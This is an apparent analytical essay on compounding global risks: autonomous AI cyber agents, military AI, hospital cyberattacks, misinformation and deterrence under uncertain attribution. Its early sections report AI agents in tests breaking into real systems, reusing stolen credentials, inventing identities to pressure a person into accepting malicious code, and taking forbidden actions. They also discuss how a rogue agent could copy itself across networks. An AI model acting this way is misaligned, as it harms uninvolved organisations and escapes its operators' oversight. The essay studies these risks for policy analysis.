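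In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package meant for a fictional company. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company unconnected to the test, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The harm spread much as NotPetya's did, through a software source that unrelated users share. In the last case, a newer research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging, though it accepts that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

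In the most elaborate deception, during AISI's tests, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a real person to accept malicious code into a public software project. The person refused. Mythos 5 took actions it was not permitted to take in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means, but AISI says agents also behaved this way when the instructions were adequate. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of thing "genie behavior".

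AISI has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, so these cases are poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. They are better evidence that the ability to stop an agent is of limited use if nobody knows it needs stopping. All of these agents ran under their operators' control, so the operators could end the runs, and AISI did so within about an hour of its first alert. But OpenAI's alarm came more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated back to April.

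Since October, most of the new reports have been about people deliberately using agents to attack. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico, Google said in November that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. They set up agents that found and exploited weaknesses in French media, entertainment and education websites without human help.

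Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an operator who let an agent spend more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations it hosted. The operator chose a group of targets, put three machines off limits and occasionally checked in with messages such as "Go on". When the provider's defences blocked it, the agent changed its approach without asking the operator. Malbear Labs, the security firm that found the records of the attack, did not link the operator to a state. The agent's reports mention access to millions of patient records, but Malbear has not said whether it checked this with the victims.

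The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) covers a break-in at an unclassified system that American intelligence analysts use. Press reports link the break-in to an autonomous hacking tool, but the attackers remain unknown. In December, the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained them at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

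*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 and rated 25 as run by AI on its own. In 2026, AI carried out attack work, alone or semi-autonomously, in 79 of 177 cases, up from 13 of 80 in 2025. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from greater attention. The 25 cases also suggest that Google's claim of a "first" depends on a strict definition of full automation.

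### The argument about military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar worry most about agents that states might build. They argue that military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out cyber operations with full autonomy, are a credible route to catastrophe. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI tools can already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack, and the remaining work is mostly to join them together.
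2. States will want such agents and will aim them at electricity, water and fuel, because threats to civilian life are useful for coercion. A smaller state might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership.
3. Competition will push states to field the agents before they have tested them properly.
4. An agent that escaped control could copy itself across the world's networks and divide itself among many machines, and defenders would have to find every piece.
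5. An uncontrolled agent designed to attack infrastructure could therefore do catastrophic damage.

Developments since 2025 support Step 1. That year, Dubber and Lazar called autonomous decision-making at the end of an attack the weakest link. They expected critics to say that agents were too brittle to work unsupervised, and replied that computer networks are an orderly environment in which even simple worms have done enormous damage. In 2026, agents have kept up intrusions for days or weeks with little or no human direction. There is still no public evidence that any military has deployed the kind of agent Dubber and Lazar describe.

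Step 2 is less secure. A state that wants to coerce another must be able to call off the attack once its victim gives in, and an agent it cannot control is poorly suited to this. The dead hand deters only if the enemy knows about it, but Dubber and Lazar themselves observe that disclosing a software weakness destroys its value, since the other side can repair it. A state could announce the weapon without explaining how it works, but the enemy might not believe it.

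The July incidents lend some support to step 3. If two leading AI companies and a government safety institute all misjudged their own tests, a military in a hurry could easily do the same.

I think most of the disagreement should be about step 4.

In the July incidents the models stayed on computers that their operators controlled, and Anthropic reports that Claude never copied itself out. Dubber and Lazar accept that a large model scattered across many machines would run slowly and unreliably, but they expect well-resourced states to solve this within a few years. They also argue that the heavy network traffic from copying could go unnoticed, because thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without being noticed in time. This is a fair point about detection, but it doesn't show that the scattered model would work well enough to run a campaign. An easier route may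 be a smaller model that anyone can download. The agent in the telecommunications case ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models, so no developer could have switched it off.

The record of state cyber operations poses a challenge to step 5, because most have had limited effects. Hackers whom Ukraine and its allies link to Russia cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but only for a few hours. A year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains such results by a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where an operation that does better on one tends to do worse on another. NotPetya fits this well, since it was fast and very destructive but spread far beyond Ukraine.

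AI agents might ease the trade-off by doing months of preparation quickly and in many places at once. Judging by what happened in July, their operators would give up control. The damage could then be larger than in past operations but less useful to the state that caused it. This gives states a reason not to build such agents, but it is also cause for worry if they do.

Dubber and Lazar also set a fairly low bar for catastrophe. They use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition, under which the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, with roughly 230,000 deaths, sits at the lower end of the scale. A long failure of power and water across several regions could plausibly kill as many, depending on how failures spread between systems. No past cyber operation has come close to the 10% threshold.

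### Drone swarms and nuclear forces

Autonomous weapons reach physical limits much sooner than software does. Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A swarm could do far more harm, and two opposing swarms might escalate a clash before their commanders understood what was happening. No case of such escalation is well documented.

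In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) ask which military uses of AI could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. That threshold is a tenth of the lowest death toll that Sundaram and Mani list, but Maas et al. still think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it in the near term.

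Part of Maas and colleagues' case concerns cost and supply. They discuss an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who imagines small armed drones at $100 each. If half of them succeed, 100,000 casualties would require 200,000 drones, costing $20 million, and doubling this to pay for delivery gives $40 million. At the same rates, a million casualties would require 2 million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues compare these numbers with a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

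That forecast now looks poor. Ukraine alone has since produced more than a million drones in a year, so the supply of machines is a much weaker limit than it seemed. Most of those drones have human pilots, however, and many fail to kill anyone. Maas and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that states able to build such a swarm already have weapons at least as destructive. They allow for exceptions, such as swarms that deliver biological or nuclear weapons, or swarms that a government uses for genocide against its own population.

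They see much more danger where AI meets nuclear weapons, and describe six routes to catastrophe:

- A state lets AI make launch or targeting decisions.
- AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe it will, and they have less time to think.
- AI fails in a supporting system, such as the electricity grid that a command centre relies on.
- AI-generated falsehoods corrupt the information that leaders use.
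- Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- AI helps one side to find the other's nuclear forces, for example by tracking submarines, and so makes a first strike more tempting.

In all six scenarios, nuclear weapons would cause most of the deaths, and AI would make their use more likely. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Maas and colleagues note that few states seem interested in automating the launch decision itself. Still, the comparison with swarms is persuasive, because the nuclear scenarios require only one bad decision about weapons that already exist.

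### Whom to deter

A threat of punishment has to influence a person. When an agent does something that nobody ordered, there are several people or institutions one might threaten:

| Case | Developer of the AI model | Operator | Who wanted the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | None | Russian military intelligence, according to American prosecutors | The operator, at least within Ukraine |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody |
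| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic, in Irregular's test environment | Nobody |
| AISI's tests | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Nobody |
| European telecommunications provider | DeepSeek | Unidentified | The operator |

The developer can train a model to stop when it encounters a real target, but has little control over how others use a model they have downloaded. The operator chooses the task, the safeguards and the monitoring, and is usually the better party to hold responsible.

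An operator who never wanted an attack expects no benefit from it, so the earlier inequality gives a threat nothing to work on. But operators do benefit from skipping precautions, which cost time and money. Suppose that precautions cost K and reduce the chance of an incident from p to q, and that the penalty for an incident is L. A self-interested operator takes the precautions if

K < (p − q) × a × L

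where a is again the chance of correct attribution. Let K be 2, p 10%, q 2% and L 100. If attribution is certain, the right side is 8 and the precautions are worthwhile. If a falls to 0.2, the right side is 1.6 and the operator skips them. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

More care by OpenAI might have helped prevent the Hugging Face breach in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May.

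Attribution in these cases depended heavily on the operators' honesty. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It found out when OpenAI came forward. Of the three organisations that Claude broke into, the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Heavy penalties could therefore backfire by discouraging operators from searching their own records. Aviation regulators face a similar problem, and some are more lenient with pilots who report their own mistakes.

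The host state is the hardest party to threaten sensibly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement of the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Both companies are based in the United States, so the dispute was never between governments. If the agents had entered a foreign military network instead, that government would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American computers, and in AISI's case the intruder would have belonged to the British state.

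The foreign government would then have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. Retaliating could start a conflict over an accident, but accepting the explanation too easily would let deliberate attackers use the same excuse. The host state could make its account more believable by letting outsiders examine the agents' records, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. The state would be much less willing to do this if the agents were a secret weapon.

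## How harm passes from one domain to another

The argument's second premise, that the hazards interact, depends on links between domains. Four matter most here, though the evidence for them is very uneven. A single AI model can make people more capable in both biology and hacking. Hospitals, laboratories and disease surveillance depend on electricity and computer networks. False information can distort the response to an outbreak or an attack. Simultaneous emergencies draw on the same staff, money and political attention.

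### One AI model, two fields

The skills that make an AI model useful to a biologist overlap with those that make it useful to a hacker. Both kinds of work require reading technical documents, planning many steps ahead and working out why something failed. A company that trains a better general-purpose model therefore tends to improve it in both fields, whether or not it intends to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* uses its title as a term for the way AI can amplify the risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies. The Institute, an advocacy group, also funded *Converging Risks*, so the two aren't independent support for the idea.

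When one AI model can help with both hacking and biological weapons, a single release, stolen copy or failed safeguard could make both kinds of attack easier. The best documented example is probably Claude Mythos 5, which got into real systems during tests. Anthropic also thinks that, without safeguards, the model could help well-resourced attackers with biological or chemical weapons. That is a judgement about what might happen, and a trial of older models found no clear benefit for novices. Nobody is known to have used one model for both kinds of attack.

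How much this coupling matters depends on what one expects of AI. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views. On the "mirage" view, today's systems are overhyped, which would make the coupling small. On the "normal technology" view, the coupling is real but spreads slowly and unevenly through institutions. On the "autonomous power" view, the systems themselves may eventually become the threat. The hacking incidents of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the first view, at least for computers. AI's effect on biology could still lag well behind, because a model can test software in seconds, while biological experiments need someone to do the laboratory work.

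### Hospitals and the networks behind them

The link between computer networks and health is much better documented. Hospitals use their networks to look up patients' identities, allergies, scan results and drug doses. When a network fails, staff have to work on paper or wait until it is restored, and some patients need care sooner than that.

On 12 May 2017, the self-spreading program WannaCry reached the National Health Service (NHS) in England, although its creators had not specifically targeted the health service. It infected 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and related services. Another 46 reported disruption because they shared systems with infected trusts or took precautions. That evening a researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from spreading.

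Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared hospital records from the week of the attack with those from the surrounding months. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, with emergency admissions down 4% and planned ones down 9%. They cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The health department's estimate of about £92 million covers more services and the cost of restoring systems.

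Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments. This is reassuring, but the finding would not cover patients who died on a ward, or a year later because of a late diagnosis. At least 139 of the cancelled appointments were for patients with possible cancer. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that those affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. This is only an association across a whole year, and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems.

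The attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs public health care for 5.1 million people, was worse. On 14 May 2021 criminals used ransomware to scramble its files and demand payment. In response, the service switched off all its computer systems. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, report that the recovery took more than four months. Radiotherapy stopped, and staff in one department could not at first identify which patients to tell not to come. Clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose treatments from memory. O'Grady, in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*, reports that the national newborn screening laboratory lost its information system, email and phones.

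The attack hardly affected services that still kept their records on paper. This is good evidence that dependence on the network, and not just the attack, caused the harm. But Moore and colleagues interviewed 36 staff in eight groups, so their study describes how the health service coped and can't be used to estimate how many patients the attack harmed.

Later research has tried to count the harm from cyberattacks on hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. One American study in the review estimated that deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% while an attack had systems down, and that 69 to 76 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, died as a result between 2016 and 2021. Straw and colleagues also cite reports that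 a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, caused 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. Their own list of 316 harms is weaker evidence, since 184 come from Reddit posts that nobody can fully verify.

Ransomware attacks are rare for any one hospital. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, 163 of 4,531 American hospitals suffered one between 2016 and 2021, or about 0.6% a year.

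The newest cases involve refrigerators, which few people think of as computers. In mid-October 2026, attackers raised the temperatures of refrigerators in more than 700 French supermarkets. A second wave followed across Europe, and on 2 November the attackers reached cold stores used by the French blood service. ITPro's *French blood service hit by cyber attack* (2026) reports that an on-call technician noticed the temperature rising in time, and the health ministry said there were no operational consequences. The attackers were still unidentified when NPR's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) covered the case. Lotz (2026) points out in *It's not just supermarkets* that health care has weaknesses similar to the supermarkets'. Much of what attackers learn by spoiling groceries could therefore help them spoil blood or vaccines.

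Harm can pass from one domain to another without an attacker. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) describes a Microsoft outage that month, caused by an internal fault, that left hundreds of NHS hospitals and doctors' surgeries unable to confirm appointments or open patient records.

There is less evidence about how losing electricity affects hospitals. Most hospitals have generators, so a blackout of a few hours, like those in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, may harm them less than losing their records. A blackout of several weeks would be more serious, because generators need fuel and fuel deliveries also depend on electricity.

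### Losing sight of a disease

Attacks on networks can also hide an outbreak. Ransomware struck Maryland's health department on 4 December 2021, just before the omicron wave of COVID-19. The state could not publish case numbers until 20 December, when it resumed reporting its main figures (Maryland Department of Health, 2021). In the meantime, the share of tests coming back positive rose from 5.4% to 10.3%, StateScoop reports. The state did not report the number of deaths for nearly the whole month, according to Maryland Matters' *A Month After Cyberattack, Health Officers and Lawmakers Detail Continued Outages*.

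Sixteen days is about three generations of spread in the earlier worked example. Maryland still had some data during the gap because its hospital figures continued to appear. Lawfare argues that the gap mattered well beyond the state. That may be true, but no one seems to have shown that it led to more infections.

A 2024 ransomware attack on South Africa's public laboratories comes closer to measuring the effect. It disrupted the laboratories for 40 days, and Pillay (2024), in *Cyberattack on the NHLS Network*, describes severe delays in processing samples and releasing results. The laboratories count CD4 cells in the blood of people with HIV to see how far the virus has damaged the immune system. If the count is low, they automatically test the same sample for cryptococcal disease, a dangerous fungal infection. *Ten years on*, a review of the screening programme, shows that CD4 testing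 fell during the attack and that the laboratories found markedly fewer cryptococcal infections. There is no reason to think fewer people had the infection. It doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the missed cases endangered the patients themselves but did not start an epidemic.

### False information

False information about an outbreak does harm by changing how people respond to it. People who believe a vaccine is poisonous may refuse it, and a government that believes the disease is a foreign weapon may spend its time looking for an enemy. The harm can be very large when false information misleads a country's leader.

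South Africa is also the clearest example of this. In the early 2000s President Thabo Mbeki took seriously the false claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) attributes more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 to the delay. The figure depends on a comparison with what South Africa's programme could feasibly have achieved, using Botswana and Namibia as guides, but the toll would still be enormous if the estimate were several times too high.

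Experiments find smaller effects on ordinary people. Loomba and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA*, showed about 8,000 people either false or accurate posts about vaccines. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts lowered the share who still said so by roughly six percentage points in both the UK and the US. The study measured intentions just after people read a few posts, so the effect on actual vaccination could be smaller, or larger after months of repetition.

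Neither case involved a military attack. The two cases show that false beliefs can make an outbreak deadlier, but not that an enemy can create those beliefs at will. Medvedev's undocumented claims about American laboratories are closer to deliberate disinformation, but no one has measured their effect.

False or unproven claims can also complicate the response to a cyberattack. In October 2026 hackers broke into computers at the University of New Mexico's hospitals. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026) reports that they played a synthetic voice message on hospital computers to boast about what they said they had stolen. They later claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. None of these claims had been confirmed, and the hospitals had to decide what to switch off before they knew how much was true.

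### The same staff, money and attention

Emergencies can also make each other worse just by happening together. The Irish health staff had just been through four waves of COVID-19 when they lost the use of their computers in the attack. They had no second workforce to call in, and one clinician in Moore and colleagues' study described working more than 16 hours a day. Participants found the attack more stressful than the entire pandemic up to then, and some feared that colleagues would leave.

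The strain also spreads to hospitals that nobody attacked. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More ambulances arrived, waits grew longer and more patients left without seeing anyone. Another study in Straw and colleagues' review looked at patients treated at neighbouring hospitals after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. There can't have been many such patients in one area, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but even a much smaller one would be serious.

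When the WannaCry ransomware attack hit English hospitals in 2017, national hospital activity hardly changed because uninfected hospitals took the patients. A severe pandemic would remove that spare capacity. Distance also makes it harder to move patients. In the United States, rural hospitals hit by ransomware were four to seven times as far from the nearest unaffected hospital as urban ones, in both distance and travel time.

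The evidence about money and political attention is much weaker. *Ten years on* names the withdrawal of American funding as one reason for the decline in CD4 testing, which shows that money matters to detection. But the withdrawal was a political decision that no second emergency forced. A government dealing with a war could plausibly neglect an outbreak, but this is hard to demonstrate because historians can rarely tell what a busy minister would otherwise have decided.

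### How interaction changes the odds

Couplings can greatly raise the chance of two disasters happening together while barely changing the chance of either. Suppose that a severe outbreak and a crippling cyberattack each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that the outbreak makes the cyberattack more likely, perhaps because attackers see an opportunity, and that the chance of a cyberattack in an outbreak year is 20%. The chance of both is then

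0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

or once in 500 years, which is twenty times higher. If the cyberattack still has a 1% chance in every other year, its overall chance rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. Someone who assessed the two risks separately would hardly notice the change.

Two catastrophes can be linked without one causing the other. Imagine that in one year out of ten a dangerous AI model is widely available without safeguards. In those years an AI-assisted biological attack and an AI-assisted cyberattack each have a 10% chance, and in other years neither can happen. Averaged over all years, each has a 1% chance per year, but the chance of both in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, ten times what it would be if the two risks were independent. The first coupling works this way, with a shared cause concentrating both risks in the same years.

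The 20% is invented, and there is no obvious historical figure to replace it. The attacks on Ireland and Maryland during COVID-19 don't supply one, because attacks on hospitals are common enough that some would have happened during the pandemic anyway. The National cites a count of more than 65 that disrupted American patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. At that rate, a two-year pandemic would coincide with about 27 of them by chance. To show a causal link, one would need to show that the pandemic raised the rate. Moore and colleagues say that it raised the risk, because more people worked from home and more care took place online. This is reasonable, but they don't establish a rise anywhere near as large as one from 1% to 20%.

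### When failures cause more failures

Links between domains can also turn a contained problem into a growing one. Suppose each failure in the health system causes, on average, 0.8 further failures there, and the same is true within computer networks. Ten initial failures in either system lead to 8 more, then 6.4, then about 5, and the failures stop after a total of about 50.

If networks and health are linked, so that each failure causes 0.3 failures in the other domain as well as 0.8 in its own, each failure causes 1.1 in total. Ten network failures then lead to 8 more in networks and 3 in health. Those 11 lead to 12.1, and so on.

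| Step | New failures with no link | New failures with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 67.3 |

The total grows, even though nothing inside either domain has become worse, because each failure now causes more than one other across the two domains. An epidemic grows in the same way when each patient infects more than one other person. An expert who studied only hospitals, or only networks, would find that each failure causes 0.8 others within that domain, and would correctly conclude that the domain could settle by itself.

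The growth depends on the link working in both directions. If network failures cause health failures but not the reverse, the ten original failures lead to 50 in networks and 75 in health, and then the spread stops. The total of 125 is much worse than 50, but it isn't a runaway cascade. There are dozens of studies of how cyberattacks harm patients, but much less evidence for the reverse link, in which outbreaks cause network failures. A pandemic could do this by keeping engineers at home or by pushing more work onto insecure systems, but the size of the effect is unknown.

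The model also omits repair and adaptation, which are most of what people do in an emergency. In February 2024 ransomware infected 26 Romanian hospitals. The national cyber-security centre disconnected more than 100 from the internet to stop it spreading, staff went back to paper, and most of the hospitals were working almost normally within five days. Business Today's *No screens, no systems*, which draws on a BBC report, says there were no reports of deaths or serious harm to patients. If repair and adaptation lowered the model's link between domains from 0.3 to 0.15, the total would fall from 1.1 to 0.95, and the failures would shrink instead of growing.

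The model also simplifies in several other ways that matter. It counts a cancelled appointment and a dead power station as one failure each, and it has an unlimited number of things that can fail, although real systems don't. Both simplifications make runaway growth look easier than it is. The model also leaves out an enemy who watches the repairs and attacks again, which makes runaway growth look harder than it is. Finally, it uses averages, so it can't show that one failure might cause no others while another disables a whole country's hospitals.

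### How good the evidence is

The evidence ranges from hospital statistics to pure speculation:

| Interaction | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Network failures harm patients | Hospital records in England and the United States | Documented and measured |
| Network failures hide disease | Maryland in 2021, South Africa in 2024 | Documented, but the effect on spread is unknown |
| False information worsens an outbreak | South African HIV policy, a randomised experiment | Documented, but not as a weapon |
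| Emergencies compete for staff and beds | Ireland in 2021, emergency departments near attacked hospitals | Documented and partly measured |
| Emergencies compete for money and attention | General reasoning | Plausible |
| One AI model raises danger in biology and cyberspace | Hacking incidents, company assessments | Observed for hacking, a judgement for biology |
| An engineered pathogen, a cyberattack and autonomous systems combine | None | Conjecture |

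Cases that join two domains are therefore fairly common. No known case combines an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack and autonomous systems. That is weak reassurance, because some of the technology is only a year or two old, and it makes any probability for the combined event guesswork.

The documented cases are far too small to count as global catastrophes. Only the South African HIV estimate reaches hundreds of thousands of deaths, and those are attributed to the government's own policy rather than an attack.

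For anything much larger, researchers mostly rely on expert opinion. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists about a United Nations list of 302 hazards. Drawing on 254 responses, they identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including deadly pandemics, infrastructure disruption and international armed conflict. They added AI and climate change as processes that could amplify the others. The list is sensible, but it reflects experts' judgments about what could happen, and their agreement can't replace evidence from actual cases.

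### Links that dampen harm

Critics can reply that the connections that spread harm also carry help. Patients reached working hospitals by the same roads that brought extra patients to overstretched ones. Ghafur and colleagues suggest that news and social media may have helped during WannaCry by showing patients which hospitals were in trouble. In Ireland, private hospitals treated public patients, and *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes the private sector as of major importance during the attack and its aftermath.

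The strongest example is the COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus online on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its American government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later, without needing a sample of the virus. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year of use. The internet accounts for only part of that benefit, since the trials and manufacturing took much longer than the design, but even a small part would far exceed the deaths so far traced to cyberattacks on hospitals.

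*Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* (Giordano, 2026) recommends wider genetic monitoring for disease and AI tools to detect outbreaks early. Both are proposals, but they could help by using the same links between biology and computing that others see as a source of risk.

Not every connection is a danger, and a less connected world would not necessarily be safer, because connections also carry help. But much of that help travels over the network, which an attacker may disable. What happens then depends on what people can still do without it. Some Romanian doctors said they adapted well because hospitals had gone digital recently enough for staff to remember the old methods. In Ireland, many staff had never kept records on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to teach them how.

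## Why threats of retaliation lose force

In the baseline case, an attack was worth 50 to the attacker and the expected penalty was 72, so the threat worked. That penalty assumed a 90% chance of correct attribution, which is far better than a defender could expect after a disguised release of disease. If the chance falls to 30% and nothing else changes, the expected penalty is

0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24

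and the attack becomes worthwhile. The break-even point is 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 × 100 = 50. A defender who starts at 90% can therefore lose a fair amount of accuracy without tempting this particular attacker, but not two-thirds of it. To make up for attribution as poor as 30%, the defender would have to raise the cost of retaliation from 100 to more than 208.

### The cost of a false accusation

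So far the only mistake in the formula is letting a guilty state off. A defender can also punish an innocent one, and this weakens deterrence too, because a state that expects to suffer anyway has less to lose by attacking. Let w be the chance that a state suffers retaliation even if it holds back. The condition becomes

s × B < (a × r − w) × C

If w is 10%, the deterrent effect of the threat falls from 24 to 14. The same 10% would cut the baseline figure from 72 to 62, which is still enough to deter. If a government is certain that its rival will blame and punish it for the next outbreak, the threat of retaliation gives it no reason to avoid causing one.

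*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives a more general version of this condition. The paper, written with cyberattacks in mind, distinguishes three mistakes a defender can make, each with a real example.

| Mistake | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missing an attack | The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or local saboteurs |
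| Blaming the wrong party | In 1998 the Pentagon attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel |
| Seeing an attack that isn't there | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers as a test |

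The Abu Dhabi case is the most worrying of these because the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq at the time, which made the false attribution easy to believe.

### Suspects who hide behind one another

Baliga and colleagues show that when attribution is uncertain, deterrence cannot be analyzed as it usually is, with one defender and one attacker. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. The defender sees some evidence, estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates only if it is confident enough, because hitting an innocent party would leave it worse off. If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the defender blames that suspect for more attacks. The other suspects then look more innocent, face less retaliation, and attack more often.

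An example from the paper, with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the suspects, makes this concrete. The countries are only labels and the numbers are invented. At any time Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody has an opportunity to attack, with equal probability, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who did it. An attack can leave evidence that looks Israeli, evidence that looks Saudi, or nothing at all:

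| Attack by | Iran notices nothing | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. When the evidence points to Israel, the weight on Israel is 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 and the weight on Saudi Arabia is 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17. Iran is therefore 76% sure that Israel is guilty, and it retaliates.

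Suppose that Saudi Arabia becomes more aggressive and attacks at every opportunity. Its weight doubles to 0.33, and Iran's confidence that Israel is guilty falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating against Israel, so Israel no longer has retaliation to fear and also attacks at every opportunity. Israel's motives and weapons have not changed, nor has the quality of Iran's evidence.

Real operations fit this pattern. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. North Korea was a good choice because it already had a reputation for such attacks. The US National Security Agency reported that Russian hackers had also used Iranian tools in the Middle East. In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues find that a state planning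 such a deception will prefer to imitate aggressive rivals whose attacks are normally easy to identify.

This matters for biological weapons, although the model was not built for them. If AI lets more groups mount an attack, every state that might want to attack can hide among more suspects, even if AI does not help its own scientists. AI could therefore weaken deterrence more than the number of newly capable groups would suggest.

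Better detection can backfire in the same way. Suppose the original numbers still hold, except that Iran now notices every Israeli attack, and the ones it used to miss leave evidence that looks Saudi. Such evidence used to prove Saudi guilt, but now it is more likely to come from Israel, so Iran's confidence that Saudi Arabia is responsible drops from 100% to 38%. Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts to attack at every opportunity. As before, this makes Israel less suspect when the evidence looks Israeli. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel as well, so it punishes no attacks even though it notices more of them.

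Even strictly better evidence can make attacks more likely. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of computer code that only North Korea uses. Finding the snippet in an attack proves North Korean guilt, but an attack without it now seems less likely to be North Korean than it did before the discovery. American officials become less willing to retaliate in those cases, which North Korea can exploit. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, the chance of an attack rises from 25% to 33%.

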